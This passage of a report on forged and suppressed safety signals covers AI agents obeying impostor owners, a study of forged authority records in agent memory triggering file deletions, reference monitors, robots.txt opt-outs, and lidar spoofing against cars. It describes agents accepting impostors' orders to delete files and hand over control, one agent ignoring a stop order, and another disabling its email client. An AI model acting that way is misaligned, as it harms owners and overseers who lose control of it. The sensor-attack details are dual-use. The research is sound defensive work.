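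To deal with half-finished work, OpenAI asks the model to prepare for an abrupt stop before it does anything irreversible, for instance by backing up the current state. This lowers $D$ for both genuine and forged stops. The 2025 rules also require every agreed task to have a shutdown timer, after which the agent does nothing more until someone confirms a new scope. Blocking a stop command can therefore delay the halt but not prevent it, as with dead-man designs on trains. The rules also require subordinate agents to respect stop-work requests, so a forged request that the main agent accepts can halt all of them.

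### The impostor owner in *Agents of Chaos*

The best-known case of an agent obeying a false owner comes from a live trial described in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents and trying to break them. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the open-source framework that Summer Yue's email agent also used, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 as the underlying model. Each agent had its own virtual machine and long-term memory, and used email and Discord. It could run any command on its machine and edit any file in its workspace, including its own operating instructions.

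Each agent had an owner, the person who set it up and kept administrative control. Everyone else was a non-owner but could reach the agent through the same channels. Shapira and colleagues warn against confusing displayed identity with verified authority. On Discord, users can change their display names whenever they like, but the ID number behind each account stays the same.

In the eighth case study, a non-owner used the owner's name. The agent noticed the impostor in one channel but accepted the same false name in a new one, where it complied with requests to shut down, delete files and hand over control.

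The agent recognized the impostor in the first channel, so it could sometimes tell an impostor from its owner. But what it worked out there didn't protect it in the next conversation, and a forger can keep opening new conversations until one works. If the host had checked the account ID, it would have gotten the same answer in both channels.

The three requests should also require different amounts of proof. A low threshold may be reasonable for a shutdown that the owner can reverse, because it asks the agent for restraint. Deleting files destroys work, and transferring control gives the impostor all the owner's powers and lets the impostor ignore the owner's later stop orders. An agent that applied these different standards correctly might have shut down, but it would have refused the other two requests. In this case, the lack of a separate check on who controlled the agent did more harm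 than any excessive caution.

A request that sounds careful can also do damage. In another case, an agent faced a conflict about keeping information confidential and had no tool for deleting an email. It disabled its entire email client without properly checking that the sensitive information was gone, so the information may have remained accessible.

Shapira and colleagues designed the trial to find weaknesses, and a single example is enough to establish one, so the trial doesn't show how often impostors succeed. They also report failed attempts, including one in which an agent rejected social engineering. The agents may have been unusually easy to lead. They rarely pursued goals on their own and tended to ask people for detailed instructions even when told to act autonomously. They couldn't reliably recognise when to defer to their owner, so the agent that deferred to an impostor might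 also have failed to consult its real owner.

### What a claimed rank adds

A single case can't separate the effect of the false name from the effect of being asked. Leong tested this more systematically with harmless file-deletion tasks on simulated files. Leong withdrew the main interpretations of the study's first version in a revision dated 20 October 2026, and the results here all come from that revision.

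In the main set-up, an agent manages files and has a tool for deleting them. Its memory contains a genuine record with an instruction to preserve the files and a forged record, marked as coming from a higher authority, with an instruction to delete them. The genuine record is a deference signal, and the forged one is an attempt to suppress it. With one fixed wording, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro each called the deletion tool in all 150 trials. Without the claim of authority, the same deletion record led to calls in 0, 36 and 62 percent of trials respectively. The claim therefore accounted for all of GPT-4.1-mini's calls, but Gemini-2.5-Pro called the tool in most trials even without it.

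A casual request that gave a reason but claimed no authority worked on all ten endpoints on which Leong tried it. (An endpoint is an address through which software reaches a hosted model.) Much of the weakness is therefore that agents readily act on anything in memory, whoever it claims to come from. A defence that only looks for false credentials would miss these requests. Leong tested orders to act, but KILLBENCH suggests something similar for orders to stop, since a direct order that claimed no special authority halted many agents.

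Leong's study offers little evidence that models recognise a forged claim of authority and obey it anyway. Its first version seemed to show this, because a keyword search marked 98.7 percent of GPT-4.1-mini's responses as detecting the false authority, while the model carried out the deletion in 99.3 percent. But the search mostly matched negated phrases. Two judges who read 150 of the responses without knowing the keyword results found at most one that called the claim fabricated. In a new run where models were asked to reflect first, only 25 of 509 deletions, about 5 percent, came with an expression of doubt.

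Leong also found that a simple classifier could tell from the internal numerical values of four open-weight models whether text came from the system, the user, memory or a document search, with 97.5 to 100 percent accuracy. Accuracy was already near its peak at the first layer and fell to chance when Leong removed the role markers, so the classifier was probably relying on the formatting that the host had added. This is evidence that the source label reaches the model, but not that the model uses it to decide whom to obey. The label also can't show whether a claim in the text is true.

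### Three scores for the same trials

How often do forged records work when an attacker hasn't settled on one effective wording? Leong ran 50 different prompts on 29 endpoints, about ten times each, for a total of 14,294 trials. The average deletion rate depends on what counts as a deletion:

| What counts | Average rate |
|---|---|
| A call that names the protected folder or something inside it | 1.21% |
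| The same, plus calls that delete a folder containing the protected one | 12.9% |
| Any deletion call | 20.2% |

Leong fixed the first rule before collecting the data. It can miss an agent that destroys the protected files by deleting the folder that contains them. The second rule counts those deletions, so it comes closer to measuring whether the files would have survived. But Leong chose it after seeing the data, which makes it easier to end up with a rule that happens to give a striking result. The third rule measures willingness to delete anything, including files nobody had asked the agent to protect.

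The 95 percent confidence intervals for the first two figures, 0.5 to 2.1 percent and 6.6 to 20.1 percent, don't overlap, so the choice of rule matters more here than chance variation between models. Of the three figures, 12.9 percent is the most relevant to somebody deciding whether to trust an agent with important files, but it needs confirming on new data under a rule fixed in advance.

The agent's standing instructions also matter a great deal. In the tests above, the system prompt didn't forbid deletion, and only the memory record told the agent to preserve the files. In a separate test, 15 models received 50 new prompts and a system prompt that gave read-only access and explicitly prohibited deletion. They made deletion calls in 1.76 percent of 7,500 trials. Both the prompts and the instructions had changed, so the improvement can't be credited to the prohibition alone. In a smaller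 experiment that varied the two separately, five models made no deletions when the new prompts were combined with the stricter instructions. A rule to hold back is probably much safer in the system prompt than in a memory that others can write to.

Leong also tested four optimised scenarios that unfolded over several turns. Under the looser instructions, 37 models made deletion calls 45.2 percent of the time on average. When software replaced unsigned content with a notice before the model could read it, the figure fell to 2.5 percent. The scenarios and models differ from those in the other tests, so these rates don't show whether longer attacks work better than short ones. Adding defensive wording to the prompt helped only some models, and attackers could get past it by adapting to it or avoiding the expected keywords.

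These rates apply to particular models at particular times. Leong chose the endpoints because they were available, and reached the hosted models through an institutional gateway that couldn't confirm exactly which version had answered. Success rates for a fixed attack also changed between testing periods. Leong has released no code or data with the revised paper, so other researchers can't yet check the scoring.

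### Checking instructions outside the model

The fall from 45.2 to 2.5 percent came from removing doubtful text before the model had to judge it. Leong also built a fuller version of this idea, a reference monitor, which is a program outside the model that decides what may enter and what the agent may do. It works at two points:

1. When a record arrives, the monitor checks its signature and whether someone has altered or replayed it. A record that fails never reaches the model.
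2. When the model calls a tool, the monitor checks the call against a token, a credential that lists what its holder may do and to which files. It blocks anything outside that scope, whatever the model has concluded about who is asking.

Leong ran 1,350 trials in an isolated test environment. In 750 of them, the monitor received a forged, altered, replayed or unsigned record, and it rejected every one. These trials ended before any record reached the model. A correctly written signature check gives the same answer every time, so the perfect score means that the code worked as intended. Leong therefore presents the result as a test of correctness, not an estimate of how well the monitor would withstand a determined attacker. A separate set of 473 attacks on the monitor found one flaw in the implementation, which Leong has fixed.

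The remaining trials tested the limits on tool use. The agent tried 83 times to delete something outside its permitted scope, and the monitor stopped every attempt. In 34 of these, the path appeared to lie inside a permitted folder but was a link to somewhere else. A check that only read the path would have allowed these deletions, so the monitor has to work out where a path leads.

The system's weakness was misuse of valid credentials. In 31 of 42 trials, someone holding a valid token got the agent to delete files within the token's scope. The monitor worked as designed, since the token allowed those deletions. But a signature only shows which key signed the request. The person using the key may have stolen it, be abusing a legitimate position, or have been deceived by someone else. Narrow tokens limit the damage, because a token for one folder can't be used to empty another, but the model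 or a person must still judge requests within the token's scope.

If the same monitor checked stop orders, it might reject a genuine one, just as a security check on rail alarms might reject a genuine alarm. An owner in a hurry, perhaps using a borrowed phone, may not have the key to hand. Strict checking of stop orders therefore makes sense only if the genuine owner can pass the check without effort.

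The host can often recognise an agent's owner by their account's fixed ID in every channel and end the agent's process itself, without asking the model to interpret the message. With this check, the impostor in the *Agents of Chaos* case would have failed in the second channel as well as the first. A stop order handled this way also can't disappear when the conversation is summarised, and the model can't ignore it as Yue's agent did. Someone who takes over the owner's account could still halt the agent, so changes of ownership need a further check that stop orders don't.

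## Opt-out flags for crawlers and web agents

An agent's host can recognise its owner by an account ID because they have dealt with each other before, but a website usually has no such history with the crawlers that visit it. The site therefore posts its preferences where any visitor can find them and relies on visitors to check.

### How a crawler reads robots.txt

Martijn Koster defined robots.txt in 1994, and Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *RFC 9309*, later turned it into a formal standard. A crawler that follows the standard does three things:

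1. It requests the file from the top level of the site. It can reuse its copy, normally for no more than 24 hours.
2. It looks for the group of rules addressed to its own name. If there isn't one, it uses the group addressed to everyone, and if that is missing too, no rules apply.
3. For each page, it follows the rule that matches the most characters of the page's address. A rule that allows /archive/press/ therefore overrides one that disallows /archive/. If two rules tie, "allow" wins, and a page that no rule matches is open.

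A group addressed to one crawler replaces the general group for that crawler. *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026) gives an example in which the general group closes a folder, but one named crawler may still enter it because its own group allows everything. A site owner who adds a group for one crawler has to repeat any general bans that should still apply to it.

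### When the file is missing or the server fails

The standard also covers what a crawler should assume when it can't read the file:

| What happens when the crawler asks for robots.txt | What the crawler does |
|---|---|
| The server replies that the file is unavailable (codes 400–499) | It may access everything |
| The server fails (codes 500–599) or the network does | It must assume that the whole site is closed |
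| The server keeps failing for a long time, such as 30 days | It may treat the file as unavailable, or keep using an old copy |
| More than five redirects in a row | It may treat the file as unavailable |
| Some lines make no sense | It follows the lines it can read |

These defaults are reasonable when there is no adversary. A missing file usually means the owner never wrote one, and treating that as a refusal would close much of the web to search engines. A server error is not evidence of the owner's wishes, and fewer visits help a struggling server.

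An adversary can exploit either default. Deleting robots.txt removes the opt-out, and making the server fail has the same effect as forging an opt-out for the whole site. A broken coastal sensor can similarly clear a radio band when no radar is present. The extra harm from a server failure is usually small, because the site has also lost its human visitors. It is larger if only robots.txt fails, since people can still use the site and its owner may not notice that search engines have stopped visiting.

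Site owners can also suppress their own flags by accident. If a firewall answers a crawler's request for robots.txt with a 403 ("Forbidden") error, the crawler may, under the standard, try every page. This matters only if the firewall leaves some pages unblocked.

### Flags about use

Robots.txt controls which pages a crawler may fetch, but not what its operator does with them. A newspaper that wants readers from search engines but doesn't want its articles used to train models needs a different flag.

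Some sites put an opt-out flag in the code of each page. Microsoft has treated two such flags, the NoArchive and NoCache tags, as AI opt-outs. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that Microsoft will stop doing so on 1 March 2027, and that sites which rely on the tags will lose their Microsoft opt-out unless they switch to a new signal.

Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, introduced another set of flags in September 2025. Allen's *Giving users choice with Cloudflare's new Content Signals Policy* explains that a site can allow or refuse the use of its content for search, for AI training, and as input for AI answers. Omitting a flag neither grants nor refuses permission for that use. Cloudflare already managed robots.txt files for 3.8 million domains whose owners had asked it to refuse training on their behalf,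 and it said it would add the flag refusing training to those files.

So far these signals seem to have little effect. Search Engine Roundtable quotes Google's John Mueller as saying that, as far as he knows, no crawler or language model uses them. Few large publishers have adopted them either. IPTC's *robots.txt — Content-Signal*, a survey of 502 news sites, found them on 21.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, is working on a common vocabulary. By November 2025 the working group had failed to agree on a final text, and the IETF's *Session Summary* (2025) describes the work as effectively "back to square one". The group then cut many of the disputed terms. The September 2026 draft, Keller and Thomson's *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, has three categories: training a generative model, using content as input to one,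 and search. The draft still carries a notice that the group hasn't reached consensus, and in November members were using the group's mailing list to plan further meetings into 2027.

According to Kessler (2026), in *One robots.txt line, four AI companies*, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each said on 30 October 2026 that they would honour a single robots.txt opt-out from training, and an Anthropic engineer said that his company had started building support. specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* describes how the opt-out works. A site opts out by writing a group of rules for a made-up crawler name that no bot needs to use. Companies in the scheme look for that group and don't train on the pages it lists, though they may still fetch them for other purposes. Crawlers outside the scheme will normally skip the group because it names a different crawler.

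Abu-Fadel (2026) notes in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that the companies have given different timelines. They may also interpret the flag differently. Rijo reports that Google will also apply it to grounding, in which Gemini uses web pages to support its answers.

### European law

In the EU, an opt-out can have legal force. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use. For online content, the reservation should be machine-readable. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations.

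A code of practice accompanying the Act commits its signatories to use crawlers that follow robots.txt, including later versions that the IETF shows to be workable. The code is voluntary, though the Internet Society's *AI Preferences (aipref)* says the EU is putting a lot of pressure on AI vendors to adopt it. The IETF's choice of vocabulary could therefore matter in Europe, even though the draft lets each recipient decide whether to follow a preference.

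### How a flag gets lost

A rule in robots.txt applies to a server, so it doesn't follow an article that someone copies to another site. Illyes and Thomson's draft also lets a server attach preferences to each response it sends, but these are lost if the recipient saves the content without them. Flags embedded in the file should last longer, but each format needs its own method, and plain text has no standard place for them. Software that converts an image or shrinks it for a web page may not copy the embedded data, and a screenshot never includes it. OpenAI also objected in 2024 that embedded flags can't help with older material, which it said makes up almost everything publicly available online.

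A registry avoids this by storing the preference separately, next to an identifier for the work. If the identifier is an exact digital fingerprint of the file, any re-encoding changes it and the lookup fails. A looser fingerprint, based on how the image or recording looks or sounds, can survive re-encoding but will sometimes match the wrong work.

Formatting errors can also invalidate a flag. Under the IETF draft, a single capital letter in a category's name makes the whole statement unreadable, so the crawler treats every preference in it as unknown. Crawlers also ignore schemes they don't support, so a site owner who wants to reach every crawler may have to repeat the refusal in several forms. Czech publishers, for example, have their own pair of robots.txt opt-outs, according to PPC Land.

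None of these flags applies retroactively. Illyes and Thomson specify that a crawler applies the robots.txt rules that were current when it fetched a page. A new refusal takes effect only after the crawler has retrieved the new file and fetched the page again.

### Cloudflare and Perplexity

A crawler can also avoid a flag by hiding what it is. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, of doing this.

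Cloudflare set up new domains that no search engine had indexed and barred all crawlers from them in robots.txt. It then asked Perplexity about the sites and got detailed answers about their content. According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, Perplexity fetched pages with software that posed as an ordinary Chrome browser and used IP addresses outside its published range. Cloudflare put this undeclared traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from Perplexity's declared crawlers. In the same test, ChatGPT read robots.txt and stopped crawling. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the undeclared traffic.

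Perplexity replied that its assistant isn't a crawler in the usual sense, because it fetches pages only to answer a user's question and doesn't keep them for training. The company also said that Cloudflare had confused its traffic with that of BrowserBase, a service that runs automated browsers for many customers, and that it sent fewer than 45,000 requests a day through that service. If all the undeclared traffic came from BrowserBase, Perplexity was responsible for at most 1.5 percent of Cloudflare's lowest estimate of that traffic.

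The test on the new domains doesn't depend on that estimate, and it is good evidence that Perplexity retrieved pages whose owner had barred crawlers. But each retrieval followed a question about the site, so the test doesn't show whether Perplexity visits such sites unprompted. Cloudflare also sells protection against bots, so it had a commercial interest in the result. The alleged disguise is harder to defend than the disregard for robots.txt, because a company that thinks its software is exempt from crawler rules can still identify that software and let the site decide whether to serve it.

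### How often crawlers comply

In the most careful measurement of robots.txt compliance, *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues changed the rules on their own institution's websites and used 40 days of server logs to see how 130 self-declared bots responded. Bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules. Some kinds of bot, including AI search crawlers, rarely requested the robots.txt file. Changing the rules made it much easier to tell whether a bot was obeying them or had no interest in the closed pages, though compliance rates may differ on other institutions' sites.

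Industry counts cover more sites but give less insight into causes. TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access, reported that about 13 percent of AI bot requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3 percent in the last quarter of 2024. *Explaining robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 15 percent of AI fetchers in Europe ignored the file. These figures aren't directly comparable, since one counts requests and the other counts fetchers.

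Counts like these tend to miss crawlers mistaken for human visitors, which makes compliance look better than it is. But some of the recorded violations come from companies that openly refuse to apply the rule to certain software. Fox (2026) found in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers* that robots.txt works for training and search crawlers, but most fetchers acting on a user's request ignore it.

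### Proving who is visiting

Fox recommends that sites block those fetchers at the server by the name they give. But PPC Land points out that any scraper can call itself GPTBot, the name of OpenAI's training crawler, and that a site trusting the name alone will let it in. OpenAI therefore publishes the IP addresses its crawler uses, and a site can check a visitor's address against the list. This works only while the list is current, and shared cloud addresses may later pass to someone else.

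Web Bot Auth, a scheme that another IETF group is developing, uses signatures instead. The bot's operator publishes a public key on its own domain. The bot tells the site where to find the key and signs part of each request, including the site's name and an expiry time, which limit replay. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests this way.

Request signatures protect legitimate bots from impersonation and let a site admit one company's crawler while refusing another's. They don't expose a scraper that poses as a person, because people's browsers don't sign requests either. A site that blocked all unsigned requests would therefore block its human readers too.

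Sites that can identify bots no longer have to rely on flags. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked training bots and agents from pages with ads on domains new to its service, as it announced in *New options to manage AI traffic* (2026). Search crawlers can still enter, unless they also collect training data. About 21 percent of all websites use Cloudflare, according to Search Engine Roundtable, so its defaults could affect much of the web as new sites join.

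### Who can set a flag

A bot's signature doesn't prove who wrote the opt-out it finds. An encrypted web connection protects robots.txt from tampering in transit and proves that it came from the right domain, but the domain's operator may not own the content. A blogging platform's robots.txt applies to thousands of authors, some of whom may want AI companies to use their work. Cloudflare can also write a site's flag, and it places its managed rules ahead of any existing file. Keller and Thomson warn that unless a preference identifies its source, recipients should assume nothing about where it came from. EU law refers to a reservation by the rights holder, so whether the rights holder made the opt-out could matter in court.

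When several preferences apply to the same content, the IETF draft by default lets one refusal override any permissions. If an author permits training and the platform refuses it, the result is a refusal. As with the OR rule in cooperative sensing, an attacker can forge an opt-out with one false refusal, but must remove every copy of a genuine one to suppress it. In robots.txt, by contrast, "allow" prevails when access rules tie.

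The IETF group has also discussed a proposal for verifiable grants that would lift a preference. Together with the default above, this would require proof to lift a restriction but not to impose one. Anthropic's constitution similarly has Claude scrutinise requests to unlock behaviour more closely than requests to be more careful.

There is little published evidence that anyone forges opt-outs to harm a site, though a business could gain if a rival disappeared from search results. This may be partly because an attacker who can edit a rival's robots.txt can usually do more obvious damage. Mistakes are better documented, and Fox notes that some sites may be blocking crawlers without knowing it. The lack of known forgeries is only weak reassurance, because a forged flag will remove a site from more services as more AI companies honour these flags.

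### Agents that act for a user

Perplexity's defence raises the question of whether an agent that opens one page for one person is a crawler, which the standards haven't settled. Koster and colleagues define crawlers as "automated clients", which could include such an agent. But their example is a search engine that follows links from page to page, and their stated concern is the inconvenience of crawlers visiting a whole site.

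The argument for exempting user-directed agents is that they do what a browser does. A person may read a public page, and can use software to translate it or read it aloud, so it seems odd to require the site's permission for software that summarises it. Obeying the flag also does much more harm for an agent than for a training crawler (a much larger $D$, in the terms used earlier), because an agent that skips the page it was asked about fails at its task, while a crawler has billions of other pages to use.

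Publishers reply that a reader who gets the answer from an agent doesn't visit the site or see its ads and subscription offer. At a large enough scale, this can do as much harm as training. One question can also lead an agent to open many pages the user never named. An exemption for anything done on a user's behalf would cover most of what AI search engines do.

The IETF draft's category for AI use excludes content that the user provides directly. An uploaded file is outside the category, but the group is still debating whether pasting a web address counts as providing the page. According to PPC Land, OpenAI has dropped its commitment to follow robots.txt for ChatGPT-User, the software that fetches pages at a user's request, so the compliance that Cloudflare observed in 2025 is no longer company policy.

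## Detecting human presence in cars and robots

Someone has to post an opt-out flag for it to work, but a pedestrian who steps into the road posts no such signal, so a car has to detect the person with its sensors.

### How machines sense people

Factories use the simplest methods to detect people. A light curtain is a row of parallel beams across an opening, and the machine behind it stops when anything blocks a beam. A pressure mat stops the machine when someone steps on it. Laser scanners cover a wider area, so a robot can slow down when a person enters an outer zone and stop when they enter an inner one.

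The sensor has to be far enough from the danger for the machine to stop before the person arrives. If $K$ is the person's speed, $T$ the time the sensor and machine need to react and stop, and $C$ an allowance for how far a hand can reach before the sensor notices it, the minimum distance is

$$S = KT + C$$

At a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a robot that takes half a second to stop needs 0.8 metres plus the allowance.

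Light curtains treat any loss of light as a person, so dirt or a broken lamp also stops the machine. Dead-man controls on trains work similarly. Anyone can fake a person's presence by blocking the light with a piece of cardboard, but hiding a real person is much harder.

A car can detect people with cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras supply detailed images, which a neural network processes to detect people. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes to map points on nearby surfaces in three dimensions. Radar does something similar with radio waves. It gives less detail, but it measures speed directly and works in darkness and fog. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to combine the sensors: merging the raw data, merging features extracted from each sensor's data, or merging results near the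 end of processing.

In Autoware, an open-source driving system, lidar points that the software can't identify still mark a space as occupied and can halt the car, as Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) note in *MirrorGuard*. A forger therefore only needs to fake an obstacle in the road, which doesn't have to be recognisable as a person. To hide a pedestrian, an attacker has to remove the pedestrian's lidar points altogether, because preventing the software from identifying them isn't enough.

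A car with driver assistance can brake by itself but relies on the driver to take over. A robotaxi has no driver, so it must slow down, stop, pull over or ask remote staff for help.

### Creating false obstacles

*Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) showed that flat images could fool two commercial driver-assistance systems, a Tesla Model X and a Mobileye 630. Both treated an image that appeared for a few milliseconds as a real object. A fake road sign inserted into a billboard advertisement made the Tesla stop suddenly. In another test, according to Vumetric's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By 'Phantom' Images* (2020), the car braked for a projected image of a person. The researchers knew of no such attacks outside research. The hardware is now old, so the results are weak evidence about current cars.

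SciTechDaily reports that the car's depth sensors could tell a flat image from a solid object, and that the researchers attributed the braking to a "better safe than sorry" policy. They inferred this policy from the car's behaviour. If they are right, the car had the information to reject the fake, but its designers had decided that a detection by one sensor was enough to make it brake. An early version of *Phantom of the ADAS* reports an area under the curve of 0.99 for a detector the researchers proposed, which examines an object's context, surface and reflected light.

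Lidar spoofing uses a laser to add false echoes. One early attack created a false object five metres in front of a car with a 75 percent success rate, according to *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). Most such work used a single sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues tested nine lidars in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023) and could inject a shape of their choice only on the VLP-16.

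In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues later tested spoofing on a private test road instead of in a laboratory. They created a false wall in the lidar data of a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour, injecting about 1,000 false points on average when the wall was 20 to 30 metres ahead. The lidar was another older model with a predictable scanning pattern. They also tested a research vehicle travelling at 15 kilometres an hour with Autoware driving it. It stopped for the false wall and didn't move again until the attack ended.

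Mirrors can produce false obstacles without a laser. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) drove a test car past mirrors at 8 kilometres an hour on a closed site. False points appeared in every trial, and larger mirrors produced denser clusters that looked more like a vehicle. In tests with Autoware, the false obstacles led to emergency braking. The materials cost about $60.

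### Hiding people from lidar

Researchers generally consider hiding an object more dangerous than adding one because it is more likely to cause a fatal crash, as *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) notes. Hiding an object also tends to require more sustained effort, since an attacker has to keep a pedestrian hidden until the car can no longer stop, while a false wall may cause hard braking even if it appears in only a few scans.

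Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022), in *You Can't See Me*, used a laser to make a VLP-16 lidar discard genuine echoes. With the lidar on a vehicle moving at 5 kilometres an hour, the attack removed 90 percent of an obstacle's points 92.7 percent of the time. It worked from up to ten metres away. The resulting collisions with a pedestrian and a stopped vehicle happened only in a simulator.

On the private road, Sato and colleagues hid a pedestrian beside the lane from a car that a person was driving at 60 kilometres an hour. They tested two newer lidars, a Livox Horizon and a Hesai AT128. The AT128 uses pulse fingerprinting, marking its own pulses so that it can reject other light. The table compares the attack's success rate with how often the detection software missed the pedestrian without an attack.

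| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon: attack success | Horizon: missed anyway | AT128: attack success | AT128: missed anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |

The Horizon results are strong evidence that the attack works. At 60 kilometres an hour a car needs about 20 metres to brake, not counting reaction time, and the pedestrian was almost always hidden until the car was that close. The AT128 results are weaker evidence at 20 to 30 metres, where the software missed the pedestrian about as often without the attack as with it, so the attack may have had no effect. The software probably missed the pedestrian so often without the attack because this test used general detection software, while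 the Horizon test used software from the sensor's manufacturer.

Even with a 96 percent success rate, the attack may fail to hide the pedestrian. The car covers the stretch from 30 to 20 metres in 0.6 seconds, which allows about six scans at ten per second. If each scan were independent, the pedestrian would stay hidden in all six only 78 percent of the time. A car that brakes after a single detection would then brake in the other 22 percent of cases, but it would also brake for a false object that appeared in one scan.

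In a separate test, the Autoware research vehicle, while under attack, failed to detect an inflatable car the size of an SUV and hit it at 5 kilometres an hour. Without the attack, it had stopped seven metres away. The vehicle used an older lidar and a lidar-only detector.

Mirrors can hide objects too. In Yahia and colleagues' tests, a traffic cone four metres in front of a stationary car disappeared from the lidar data at every mirror angle they tried.

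### What has changed in the sensors

Many newer lidars randomize the timing of their pulses, and some use fingerprinting. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop nearby lidars from interfering with each other, but the features also make attacks harder. Random timing defeats the main method of injecting false objects, which depends on predicting the next pulse. It doesn't stop an attacker from removing real objects, because the attacker can disrupt the echoes without knowing when they will arrive. Fingerprinting cut an earlier removal attack's success rate to about 20 percent at most on two lidars, but Sato and colleagues' new version removed at least 96 percent of the points in the targeted area.

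Stronger fingerprints are difficult to add. Sato and colleagues explain that a more complex fingerprint either requires more laser power, which could harm people's eyes, or leaves less power for measuring distant objects. They suggest that cars also look for the disordered pattern of points that a removal attack leaves, and slow down when they find it.

Cao and colleagues' best detector for removal attacks examines the directions of the lidar's returns. It caught every attack in their recordings and correctly passed 99.98 percent of normal data. If that rate applied to each scan separately, the detector would still raise a false alarm about every eight minutes on a lidar making ten scans a second. Waiting for several suspicious scans would reduce false alarms but slow the response.

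Fingerprinting doesn't help against mirrors because they reflect the lidar's own pulse. The attack resembles the relayed messages in the section on authentication, which had valid signatures but described the wrong place.

Bouferroum and colleagues propose a defence called MirrorGuard, which uses the physics of reflection instead. A false object always appears in the direction of the mirror and behind it, where the lidar couldn't detect anything directly. It also appears darker than it should, because the light hits the mirror twice. If the mirror reflects a fraction $\rho$ of the light, only $\rho^2$ remains, so a 90 percent reflective mirror leaves 81 percent. The software checks for these signs over several scans and deletes the false points.

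On nine recordings of real mirror attacks, MirrorGuard removed 96.31 percent of the false vehicle's points and left 99.99 percent of the 22.9 million other points untouched. The remaining 0.01 percent, roughly 2,000 points, is a harmless loss if the points are scattered, but if many of them belong to one person, the filter could hide that person. MirrorGuard covers flat, stationary mirrors that create false objects, but not mirrors that hide real ones.

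Sato and colleagues shared their findings before publication with companies that use lidar in self-driving cars. They acknowledge that robotaxis may have their own protections. The driving tests above used research vehicles and open-source software, so their success rates don't carry over directly to commercial robotaxis.

### Combining different kinds of sensor

Lidars of the same model share the same weaknesses, so a trick that fools one will probably fool the others. A car may also be unable to check one lidar's readings against another's. Sato and colleagues point out that lidars interfere when they scan the same area, so only one is likely to cover each part of a car's surroundings. A camera and a lidar rely on different physical principles, so an attacker who has to deceive both needs two methods that work at the same time and place.

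How much this helps depends on how the sensors' reports are combined, as it did with pooled radio sensors. Under the "better safe than sorry" policy that Nassi's team suspected, one sensor reporting a person is enough, so forging a person is easier than hiding one. Requiring a second sensor to confirm the first would have defeated the projected images, but it would also let an attacker hide a person by fooling only one sensor. If radar is added and two of the three sensors must report a person, either attack has to fool two sensors.

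In most modern systems, a neural network learns how much weight to give each sensor instead of counting votes like this, and the weights can be very uneven. Zhou and colleagues tested five camera-radar systems on recorded driving data, disturbing one sensor at a time. Disturbing the camera badly degraded object detection and distance estimates, while disturbing the radar had much less effect, so these systems depended mostly on the camera.

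The same problem affects systems that depend on lidar. Cao and colleagues' removal attack lowered the detection rate of three camera-lidar systems by 43 to 76 percent without interfering with the cameras. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on vehicle sensors, describes the same path to a collision when lidar dominates the combined result.

An attacker might also fool both the camera and the lidar. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) inserted matching false objects into the camera images and lidar data of 400 recorded scenes. The detection software accepted 88 percent of the false vehicles and 83 percent of the false pedestrians. This was a digital simulation that assumed both physical attacks had already succeeded and lined up, and coordinating them on a moving car would be considerably harder. The figures also don't show how much the matching image contributed, since the software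 might have accepted many of the lidar objects without it.

### Obstruction and defeated guards

The easiest way to stop a robotaxi is to put something real in its way. In 2023 activists in San Francisco disabled Waymo and Cruise cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. In September 2024 two men in the same city stood in front of a Waymo and asked its passenger for her phone number while the car waited.

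Better sensors can't solve this problem, because the men really were in front of the car. The deference signal was genuine, and the car was right not to drive into them. They abused the rule that lets anyone hold a car in place for as long as they like. A human driver might reverse, sound the horn or edge forward, but a robotaxi that edged towards people would endanger those who had a good reason to be there. Remote staff can call the police or find another way out, which shortens the obstruction without weakening the rule.

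The people who defeat safety guards in factories are often the workers the guards protect. A 2006 report by Germany's federation of industrial accident insurers estimated that workers had bypassed about 37 percent of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or temporarily. They usually do this because the guard slows them down or prevents a task such as setting up the machine or clearing a jam. Like the Wi-Fi operators who disabled radar detection, they notice the lost time every day, while an accident may never happen.

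Designers can make a guard harder to bypass, for example with a switch that responds only to its own coded key, but a determined worker with tools and plenty of time is hard to stop. It often works better to remove the motive by giving the machine a slow mode in which someone can set it up safely with the guard open. This makes bypassing the guard less attractive, and it doesn't add false alarms because the sensor is no more sensitive than before.

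### Signs that redirect robots

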